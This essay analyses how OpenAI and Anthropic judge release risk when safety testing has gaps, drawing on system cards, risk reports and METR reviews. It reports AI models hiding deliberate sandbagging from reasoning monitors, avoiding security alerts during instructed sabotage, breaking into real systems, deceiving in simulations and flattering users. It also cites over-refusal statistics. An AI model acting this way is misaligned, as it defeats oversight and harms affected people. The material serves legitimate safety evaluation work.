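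OpenAI's automated search for new ways around the safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation used by the models under attack. The search found more ways to get help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no methods that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

OpenAI relied on training, and on monitoring similar to what it uses internally, to guard against unauthorised action. It tested the training with the hardest ExploitGym tasks, placing a tempting but forbidden target near the assigned one. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went after the forbidden target in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The monitoring can pause a conversation, but it runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action can finish before the system reacts.

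The public version of Astra has the tightest limits on cyber work. OpenAI first gave access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI was still treating Astra's hacking ability as too dangerous to release to people outside these groups.

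### What acting early gained

The rule lets engineers start building safeguards while others are still debating the evidence. OpenAI began monitoring all tool use by Astra on August 7. If it had waited for a firm finding, a model it now considers Critical might have been used inside the company for another 25 days with less supervision. The delay also gave OpenAI time to build protections for the public release.

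Astra is only one case, and a favourable one, because the tests improved quickly enough to answer the question. In biology, OpenAI has treated its strongest models as High since ChatGPT agent, and it still calls this precautionary in the Astra card, 14 months later. Astra exceeded the warning scores for High on three tests, but OpenAI thinks that two of them may be saturated and that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. Nobody has shown whether the original decision was right about the danger. It could still have been a good decision when the harm from each possible mistake is compared, provided that the safeguards worked and did not block too much useful research.

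### Legitimate work the safeguards block

Astra's default safeguards greatly hinder defenders, who often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real, to decide which flaws to fix first. With these safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for such exploits and 7.4% of those for authorised mock attacks. With Daybreak Blue, the figures rose to 92% and 76.9%. OpenAI also warned that the monitoring might interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection with cybersecurity.

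Tests by SecureBio give a rough idea of how many more harmless biology requests a model refuses when it refuses more harmful ones. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered only 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests Astra would refuse 167 more harmful ones than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does more than about 220 times as much damage as a wrongly refused question. This seems easy to accept for weapons, but many of the harmful requests would lead to no actual harm, and the same ratio would be hard to defend for a lesser danger.

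Staged access is the usual reply to this objection, and it is a good one. A developer can reduce C by giving access to vetted defenders, without giving the same abilities to everyone else. But vetting has to happen before an emergency. Forlini reported that when Hugging Face was responding to the attack, it tried Anthropic's models, which refused to help, and then turned to an open Chinese model. Attackers can use open models too. If those models are nearly as capable as Astra, limits on Astra prevent only a small share of the harm, and r is low.

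### Safeguards that are weak or missing

A developer that uses a safeguard that doesn't work incurs C and gets no benefit. The safeguard may also do harm if the High label persuades people that the problem is under control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the April 2025 text, raises this objection in general terms, noting that the sections on safeguards mostly do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide and so commit OpenAI to little. The AI Lab Watch review of *ChatGPT Agent* adds that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that OpenAI had met its High standard for security. OpenAI has since published much more about Astra's safeguards, and outside companies attacked them before release. This answers part of the criticism, but the full Safeguards Report remains internal, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the protections were sufficient.

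Sometimes no safeguard matches the danger. Then r = 0 in the formula, and no value of p or L can justify spending money on a measure that prevents nothing. The developer has to accept the risk or refrain from building or releasing the model. Under its framework, OpenAI chooses the second option for Critical capabilities. But many acknowledged gaps have no threshold or list of duties. For example, an engineer who treats unwanted contact between a user's agents as real still doesn't know what to build.

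General measures such as isolation, monitoring and a slow expansion of access limit many kinds of harm, including some that nobody has measured. But a more capable model may get around them. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems, the model sometimes avoided setting off the top-priority alert that summons the security team. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring weaken beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that models behave well, but it has not stated the limit.

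### When nothing can be ruled out

If developers can no longer rule out High for any new model, the label no longer helps people tell models apart. OpenAI has been close to this point for some time. It gave GPT-5 the same precautionary biology rating as ChatGPT agent. After its models' scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, it began planning as though every new model could be High in cybersecurity, as it explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. By September 2026, even GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest new model, was High in both areas. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* had criticised the company for dropping its Low and Medium levels, arguing that a longer scale helped people think about how models differ.

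Giving every model High protection may be sensible even if the label no longer separates one model from another, because a safeguard costs much less to add to the next model once a developer has built it. Less information is lost than it seems, since test scores still show differences between models and OpenAI still distinguishes High from Critical. OpenAI also found Astra below High in AI self-improvement.

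Applying the rule more strictly would cause more trouble at the Critical level, where OpenAI's framework can require it to stop development. OpenAI did not apply Critical safeguards for biology because Astra had stayed below the warning thresholds, by wide margins on some tests. Astra scored at most 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75, on a test of ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. But OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary, and the tests measure performance on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

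Low scores may also become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect this behaviour if Astra attempted it. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra did so on the biology tests. Still, a developer that required firm proof that the danger was absent could not release Astra on these results, while OpenAI accepted them as enough. The company applied the "cannot rule out" standard to cybersecurity, where high scores had made the danger plausible, but accepted weaker proof of absence for Critical biology, where the scores were low and the tests less certain.

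## Releasing when the overall case shows low enough risk

OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole when it accepted low scores on imperfect biology tests as sufficient. Anthropic has made that kind of judgment its main procedure and publishes the reasoning in its risk reports.

One argument for releasing a model despite known gaps in testing is that requiring complete coverage would forbid every release. Developers can't test every version and use of a model, and some questions may have no decisive test, such as whether a model would sabotage its developer if it saw a rare opportunity. Evidence about one part of a risk can also make up for ignorance about another. To sabotage a company on its own initiative, a model needs the ability, the inclination and an opportunity to get past monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of serious sabotage,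 and that monitoring would miss 10% of attempts. Even if the developer knows nothing about the model's inclinations and assumes it would certainly try, the risk is only 2% × 10%, or 0.2%.

This calculation assumes that a model capable of sabotage is no better than others at evading monitors. If monitoring would miss 60% of attempts by such a model, the risk is 1.2%, six times as high.

### What a risk report has to argue

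Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to set out, for each danger on its list, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the protections in place and the risk that remains. The company must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy gives no figure for acceptable risk, but it commits Anthropic to admitting when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its contribution look small.

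Anthropic has no list of compulsory tests. It used to specify protections in advance for each level of ability, but came to find such lists "overly rigid". A missing test therefore has no automatic consequence. If a colleague or an outside reviewer notices it, it counts only as a weakness in the case for release. How much evidence Anthropic expects depends on how plausible the danger is. For sabotage, its policy allows an early case to "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to add evidence from monitoring, restrictions on what models can reach inside the company, and tests of whether the models deceive people.

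The threshold for automated research shows why Anthropic moved away from fixed tests. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the usual gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and the gain at double speed is 81-fold (9 × 9). A fixed set of questions can't measure this, so Anthropic has to observe its own rate of progress and estimate what the rate would have been without AI. In July 2026 it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, because progress would then not be accelerating.

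Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must also commission a full outside review if the public report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it largely decides whether outsiders must check its judgment. In practice, it has invited outside reviewers without being required to.

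### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025, five months after releasing Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the existing risk, not claiming to have met a standard set beforehand.

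Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals. It found this tolerable because the model also seemed too weak to do much with such goals. Opus 4 often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic did not consider these general points sufficient, so it also examined nine specific ways sabotage could lead to disaster, including poisoning the training data of later models and manipulating government decisions.

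METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, saw an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report, received written answers and interviewed Anthropic staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low for all nine routes. An earlier version of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, three significant issues and nine minor ones remained, none serious enough to change the conclusion.

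One significant issue was how much Anthropic could learn from a model's written reasoning. METR accepted that Opus 4 could not hide a long and complicated plan, but thought it could have simple thoughts about a misaligned goal, or about being in a test, without writing them down. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and said Anthropic's evaluations might have missed it. It thought such reasoning was unlikely, partly because earlier models had shown no sign of it and Opus 4's abilities were limited. METR also disputed Anthropic's claim that a misaligned model would gain little by sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), arguing that such a model might want to hide its abilities until it, or a successor, had a better chance to use them.

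Bowman and colleagues published with some of these disagreements unresolved because they thought the subject was too timely to wait for consensus. This was reasonable for a pilot. Customers had been using the model since May, so no release depended on the pilot.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were no longer hard enough to show that its best model was below the relevant threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a sabotage report on the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic responded to the gap in its tests with further argument that the risk was low, rather than with more safeguards or a delay.

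According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the sabotage report found that Opus 4.6 was more susceptible to misuse in some tasks where it operated a computer, and had knowingly helped in small ways with work towards chemical weapons. It was also more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others in a simulation when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. Anthropic again judged the overall sabotage risk to be very low but not negligible.

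In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the report's conclusion but not all the steps leading to it. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for whether a model pursues unwanted goals. METR thought that evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which meant the assessment could have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

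Two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic published its first regular risk report under version 3 of the policy. On sabotage, Anthropic relied on the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, what its training rewards, and how hard researchers find it to create a subtly misaligned model on purpose. On automated research, its evidence included a survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6. Asking them was sensible because people who work with a model every day notice failures that a saturated test cannot detect, but it is hard to judge how much to rely on their answers.

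METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR considered the survey uninformative because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions could have influenced the replies. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly recorded one missing response as a negative answer, which counted it as evidence that the model lacked an ability.

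The error probably made little difference to the total, but the sample size matters more. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees believes that a model could do a researcher's job, as many as 14% of all staff still might. At that rate, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Even a survey of the whole company would measure opinions about the model, and people who have not tried to automate a job may not know whether they could.

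METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before then. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published case did not adequately support it.

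### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's second regular report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased system, Model 2, as of July 15, 2026. Staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software and produce training data (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

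In those incidents, Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's tests were misconfigured and connected to the open internet. Anthropic announced three cases on July 30 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, which the first search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

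The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody at Anthropic knew about it when the February reports appeared. The February rating therefore rested partly on the absence of known incidents, even though this one had already occurred.

Anthropic organised the August argument about misalignment as eight claims, and the headings show how confident it was in each.

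| Part of the argument | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities that they are hiding | Unlikely |
| Harm to expect from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| Severe misalignment in all settings that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Harm to expect from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some settings | Low |
| Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known or setting-specific misalignment | Likely |
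| Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from undiscovered misalignment in all settings | Somewhat likely |
| The list of threats is long enough | Yes |
| Risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned | Low |

The sixth entry is the weakest because Anthropic thinks its protections are only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it has overlooked a thoroughly misaligned model. It accepts this because it considers such a model very unlikely, so its argument depends mostly on that claim. Anthropic also listed four ways it could be wrong: models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, evaluation awareness may be more common than it seems, and some misalignment that appears only in particular settings may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

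The report also disclosed problems in Anthropic's own work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also exposed a good deal of its models' written reasoning to grading during training. When training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less likely to catch bad behaviour.

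The largest lapse concerned biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025 did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to Anthropic, so the actual danger may have been modest. But Anthropic completed its February report without knowing that a safeguard was missing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse.

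Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, although its best task-based tests were saturated. It said that progress had not doubled in speed, but that it was less confident of this than before.

### METR's reviews of the August report

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment rating in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the risk report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

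This review was lighter than the one in 2025. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement supports the rating less strongly than METR's did a year earlier, but their criticism is, if anything, more informative, because they had read more than the public could.

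A case that depends on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once those abilities grow. Anthropic's policy permits such a case only at an early stage, and the models were already becoming too capable for it. For a second review, which covered the section on automated research, METR obtained a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

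METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI itself. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but it covers AI abilities in general and compares them with progress made without much help from AI. The two measures are still close enough that a confident claim that the threshold hasn't been reached is hard to defend.

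Readers can't check the estimate themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Replying in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also means that the more AI speeds up research, the more evidence Anthropic will have reason to withhold.

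### When several pieces of evidence fail together

A broad case is attractive because many weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong argument. This works only if the pieces can be wrong independently of each other. Evaluation awareness could make them wrong for the same reason, since a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

In an invented example, 27 of 135 models are secretly misaligned, and each model faces three checks. Well-behaved models always pass, while misaligned ones pass each check one time in three. If the checks are independent, only 1 of the 27 misaligned models is expected to pass all three, along with the 108 well-behaved ones. A model that passes all three therefore has a 0.9% chance of being misaligned. But if a third of the misaligned models can recognise tests and pass every check, while the rest fail every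 check, 9 misaligned models pass all three and the chance rises to 9 in 117, or 7.7%. A developer would see the same three passes in either case, but the remaining risk is more than eight times as high in the second.

Anthropic's third claim in August has this structure. Anthropic judges undiscovered severe misalignment "very unlikely" by combining four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One argument rests on the alignment assessment, and another on experience with earlier models, which comes partly from similar assessments. If awareness of tests distorted the alignment assessment, it may well have distorted the evidence from earlier models too. The other two arguments, about how Anthropic trains its models and about its experiments with deliberately bad training, are less exposed to this problem.

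The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. But a model can also wrongly believe that nothing is at stake. In the hacking incidents, Claude had been told that its targets were simulated, and it broke into real ones. Developers therefore can't simply dismiss bad test results by saying the model knew nothing was at stake, while keeping the good ones.

Evidence from actual use is less vulnerable, because real customers do not behave like a test suite. METR relied on it for Opus 4.6. It is good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour but poor evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 1% or 0.1%, and both figures seem equally likely at first. A year without a catastrophe lowers the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 49.8%, and a few weeks without one would lower it even less.

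### Whether any gap could change the conclusion

The most serious objection to an overall judgment is that it can stay the same whatever problems or gaps in the evidence appear. When tests of research ability became saturated, Anthropic turned to a staff survey. When METR found the survey uninformative, outside tests and the lack of bad news supported the same conclusion. Anthropic then learned of hacking incidents and of filters that had been off for eleven months, and the risk was still rated no higher than "low". Missing evidence never triggered a requirement in the policy to decide differently.

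A true conclusion would also survive in this way. METR had access to more evidence than the public and agreed each time that the risk was low. The August rating rose after the incidents, even though Anthropic thought the evidence might still have supported "very low", so bad news can affect the rating at least somewhat. Anthropic could also reply that a fixed list of tests would have done worse. A company bound to the saturated tests would have had to call Opus 4.6 dangerous based on scores that no longer meant much, or replace the tests, which also takes judgment.

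That reply is a valid objection to rigid lists, but METR had suggested something less rigid in its review of the pilot. It asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. For example, Anthropic could have written in February that its rating for biological weapons assumed the classifiers were running on all traffic. The discovery in April would then have triggered an immediate review of the rating. Anthropic could also say how weak its monitoring would have to be for the risk to no longer count as "low". Without such statements, readers can see that Anthropic has admitted a gap but not how large the gap could grow before it mattered. Research on overconfidence gives some reason to doubt that the people making the case can tell either.

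Anthropic accepts part of this. Its policy acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and states that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. No such body yet rules on Anthropic's reports. METR, which comes closest, can say that an argument is inadequate, as it did in May, but it can't stop a release. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though developers let it use their models for free.

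### Measuring risk against rivals' models

In its overall case, a developer could excuse almost any gap by citing marginal risk, which counts only the danger its model adds to that from rivals' models. Suppose five companies sell models that would each give a terrorist the same help, and the chance of an attack is 2% a year as long as any of the models is unprotected. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 2%, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though together they are responsible for the full 2%. If one of them skipped a test, the other four could cite its untested model as a reason their own gaps hardly mattered.

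Version 3 of Anthropic's policy allows the company to go ahead partly because its own contribution to risk is small when risk across the industry is high. Its ratings so far do not depend on this argument, since "very low" and "low" describe absolute risk. If Anthropic does use the argument, it must compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must also approve. These conditions expose the reasoning to scrutiny, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can use it to justify.

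Anthropic defends this approach as it defended dropping its promise to pause, by arguing that careless developers would otherwise set the pace. It adds that careful developers would lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. In the example with five companies, one company's withdrawal would indeed save nobody. GovAI also thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would raise the background risk against which every company measures the risk of its models.

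Dario Amodei made a broader case in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company raises the industry's standard by showing that careful development is possible, and he thinks this works far better when the company is at the frontier. But the marginal-risk argument is weakest at the frontier, because a developer whose model has an ability that no rival's model has is adding all of the risk from that ability, at least until the others catch up.

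Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors with a model past the automated-research threshold, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it must match those protections or wait. Both promises depend on knowing what other companies are doing, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information. Neither promise applies in those cases, so the company is free to proceed.

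Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic would not take advantage of this freedom is that it has already delayed a release. It had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Amodei believes that Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. The delay shows that a developer weighing the overall case can decide against immediate release. But Anthropic chose the delay itself, and the executives who made that choice also decide whether a risk report is adequate.

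## Holding a release until the gap has been tested

Some critics think a developer should hold a model back until someone has run the missing safety test, even if the developer argues that the release is justified without it.

### The argument for waiting

David Robinson came to this view at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic (summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching what happens and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). He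 thinks companies now need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough backup systems and slow planning that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In an extract on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also argued that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

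The same article pointed out that aviation and nuclear engineering learned from disasters that killed thousands of people, so these industries also became safe partly by trial and error. Robinson answers that AI companies can hire people who already know those lessons. This should work for backup systems and emergency procedures, but he doesn't think it is enough for alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. He calls alignment a science problem because "we don't know how" to solve it. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* described his worry that models may recognise alignment tests and behave quite differently in real use. Since nobody knows how to build the test that alignment needs, Robinson is asking companies not to build much more capable models until the science exists, which could take years.

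According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism correct and thought that practices suited to the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

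Miles Brundage, who had complained about the missing system card for o3-pro, makes a narrower objection to the evidence OpenAI would need before holding back a release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI progress as a series of increasingly useful systems, each made safe by learning from the one before. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reported that Brundage thought this view tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, an untested area could never stop a release, because the evidence would have to come from the missing test.

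After Robinson resigned, Brundage wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He opposes shipping flaws they already know about when this "just speeds up shipping" and not learning. This distinction is useful for judging an acknowledged gap. If a week of testing would settle the question, it is hard to justify releasing the model as an experiment.

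Dario Amodei wants the law to require developers to hold some releases for testing. In June 2026, he proposed mandatory outside testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated research, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he based the proposal on aircraft inspection. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

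Amodei extended these ideas in his November 30 essay. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wants risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to help build its successors. A company could still release the model during that wait. A separate proposal, reported in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

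A legal duty to test does not guarantee that developers wait for the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed CAISI would therefore leave gaps in testing without delaying releases. Mowshowitz expressed a related doubt in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the major developers already test their models before release and that the tests need not have any "teeth".

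### When a test is worth the delay

The choice between testing first and releasing now is another comparison of costs. Let q be the chance that the test changes the decision, H the harm avoided if it does, and D the cost of the delay. The developer should test first if

q × H > D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has an updated chatbot ready but no test for one kind of harmful behaviour. Building and running one would take three weeks, and each week of delay costs $7 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, so D is $21 million. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the problem. If it does, the test would have a 60% chance of finding it, and the company would always act on a bad result, so q is 5% × 60%, or 3%. If the problem reached the public, it would do $20 million of damage a day for the 50 days it took to notice and fix, so H is $1 billion.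 The company should wait, because q × H is $30 million, which is more than D.

If it would notice the problem and reverse the update within four days, H falls to $80 million and q × H to $2.4 million, so it should release. The break-even point is 35 days. Defenders of iterative deployment and critics like Robinson can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same rule. The defenders are thinking of problems that a company can spot and undo. Robinson is worried about a loss of control that nobody could undo, which makes H very large.

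The value of q depends on the managers as well as the test. If they would release the model half the time despite a bad result, q drops to 1.5% and q × H to $15 million, less than the delay costs. Mowshowitz's complaint about teeth amounts to saying that q is close to zero. But a company can't use this as a reason to skip the test, because it could raise q by agreeing to act on the result.

False alarms add to D. If the test wrongly flagged one in ten models without the problem, and each false alarm cost another $40 million in delay, false alarms would add an average of $3.8 million. Waiting would still be worthwhile in the original example, but by a smaller margin.

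### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to check things like mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so they were not designed to catch everyday flattery.

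Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but its launch process did not include a test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

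OpenAI thought that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This also helps explain why the A/B tests missed the problem. Like the ratings, the tests measured what users liked, and people often like flattery. The favourable result was therefore poor evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

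The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it had only qualitative evidence and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations when it announced an update.

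OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a danger and could have known that no launch test covered it, but it did not tell users. It probably should have waited to release the update until it had tested for sycophancy. Researchers at Anthropic had published test questions in 2022 that OpenAI could have built on, and the testers' unease suggested that a bad result was more likely than usual. Reversing the update quickly limited the harm, as defenders of iterative deployment would expect. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and the reversal could not undo the unknown number of decisions people had already made on the flattering chatbot's advice.

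### Problems found in Astra and an internal model

Two problems with GPT-6 Astra are harder to classify. Astra never attacked the forbidden targets in OpenAI's own test, but it went out of bounds in 12% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI had foreseen the danger and tested for it, but it remained uncertain whether the good result would hold in a different setting. OpenAI acknowledged this only in general terms, in the caveat about reliability that it added to the system card after launch. The simulations did no damage, and Astra may have recognised some of them as simulations.

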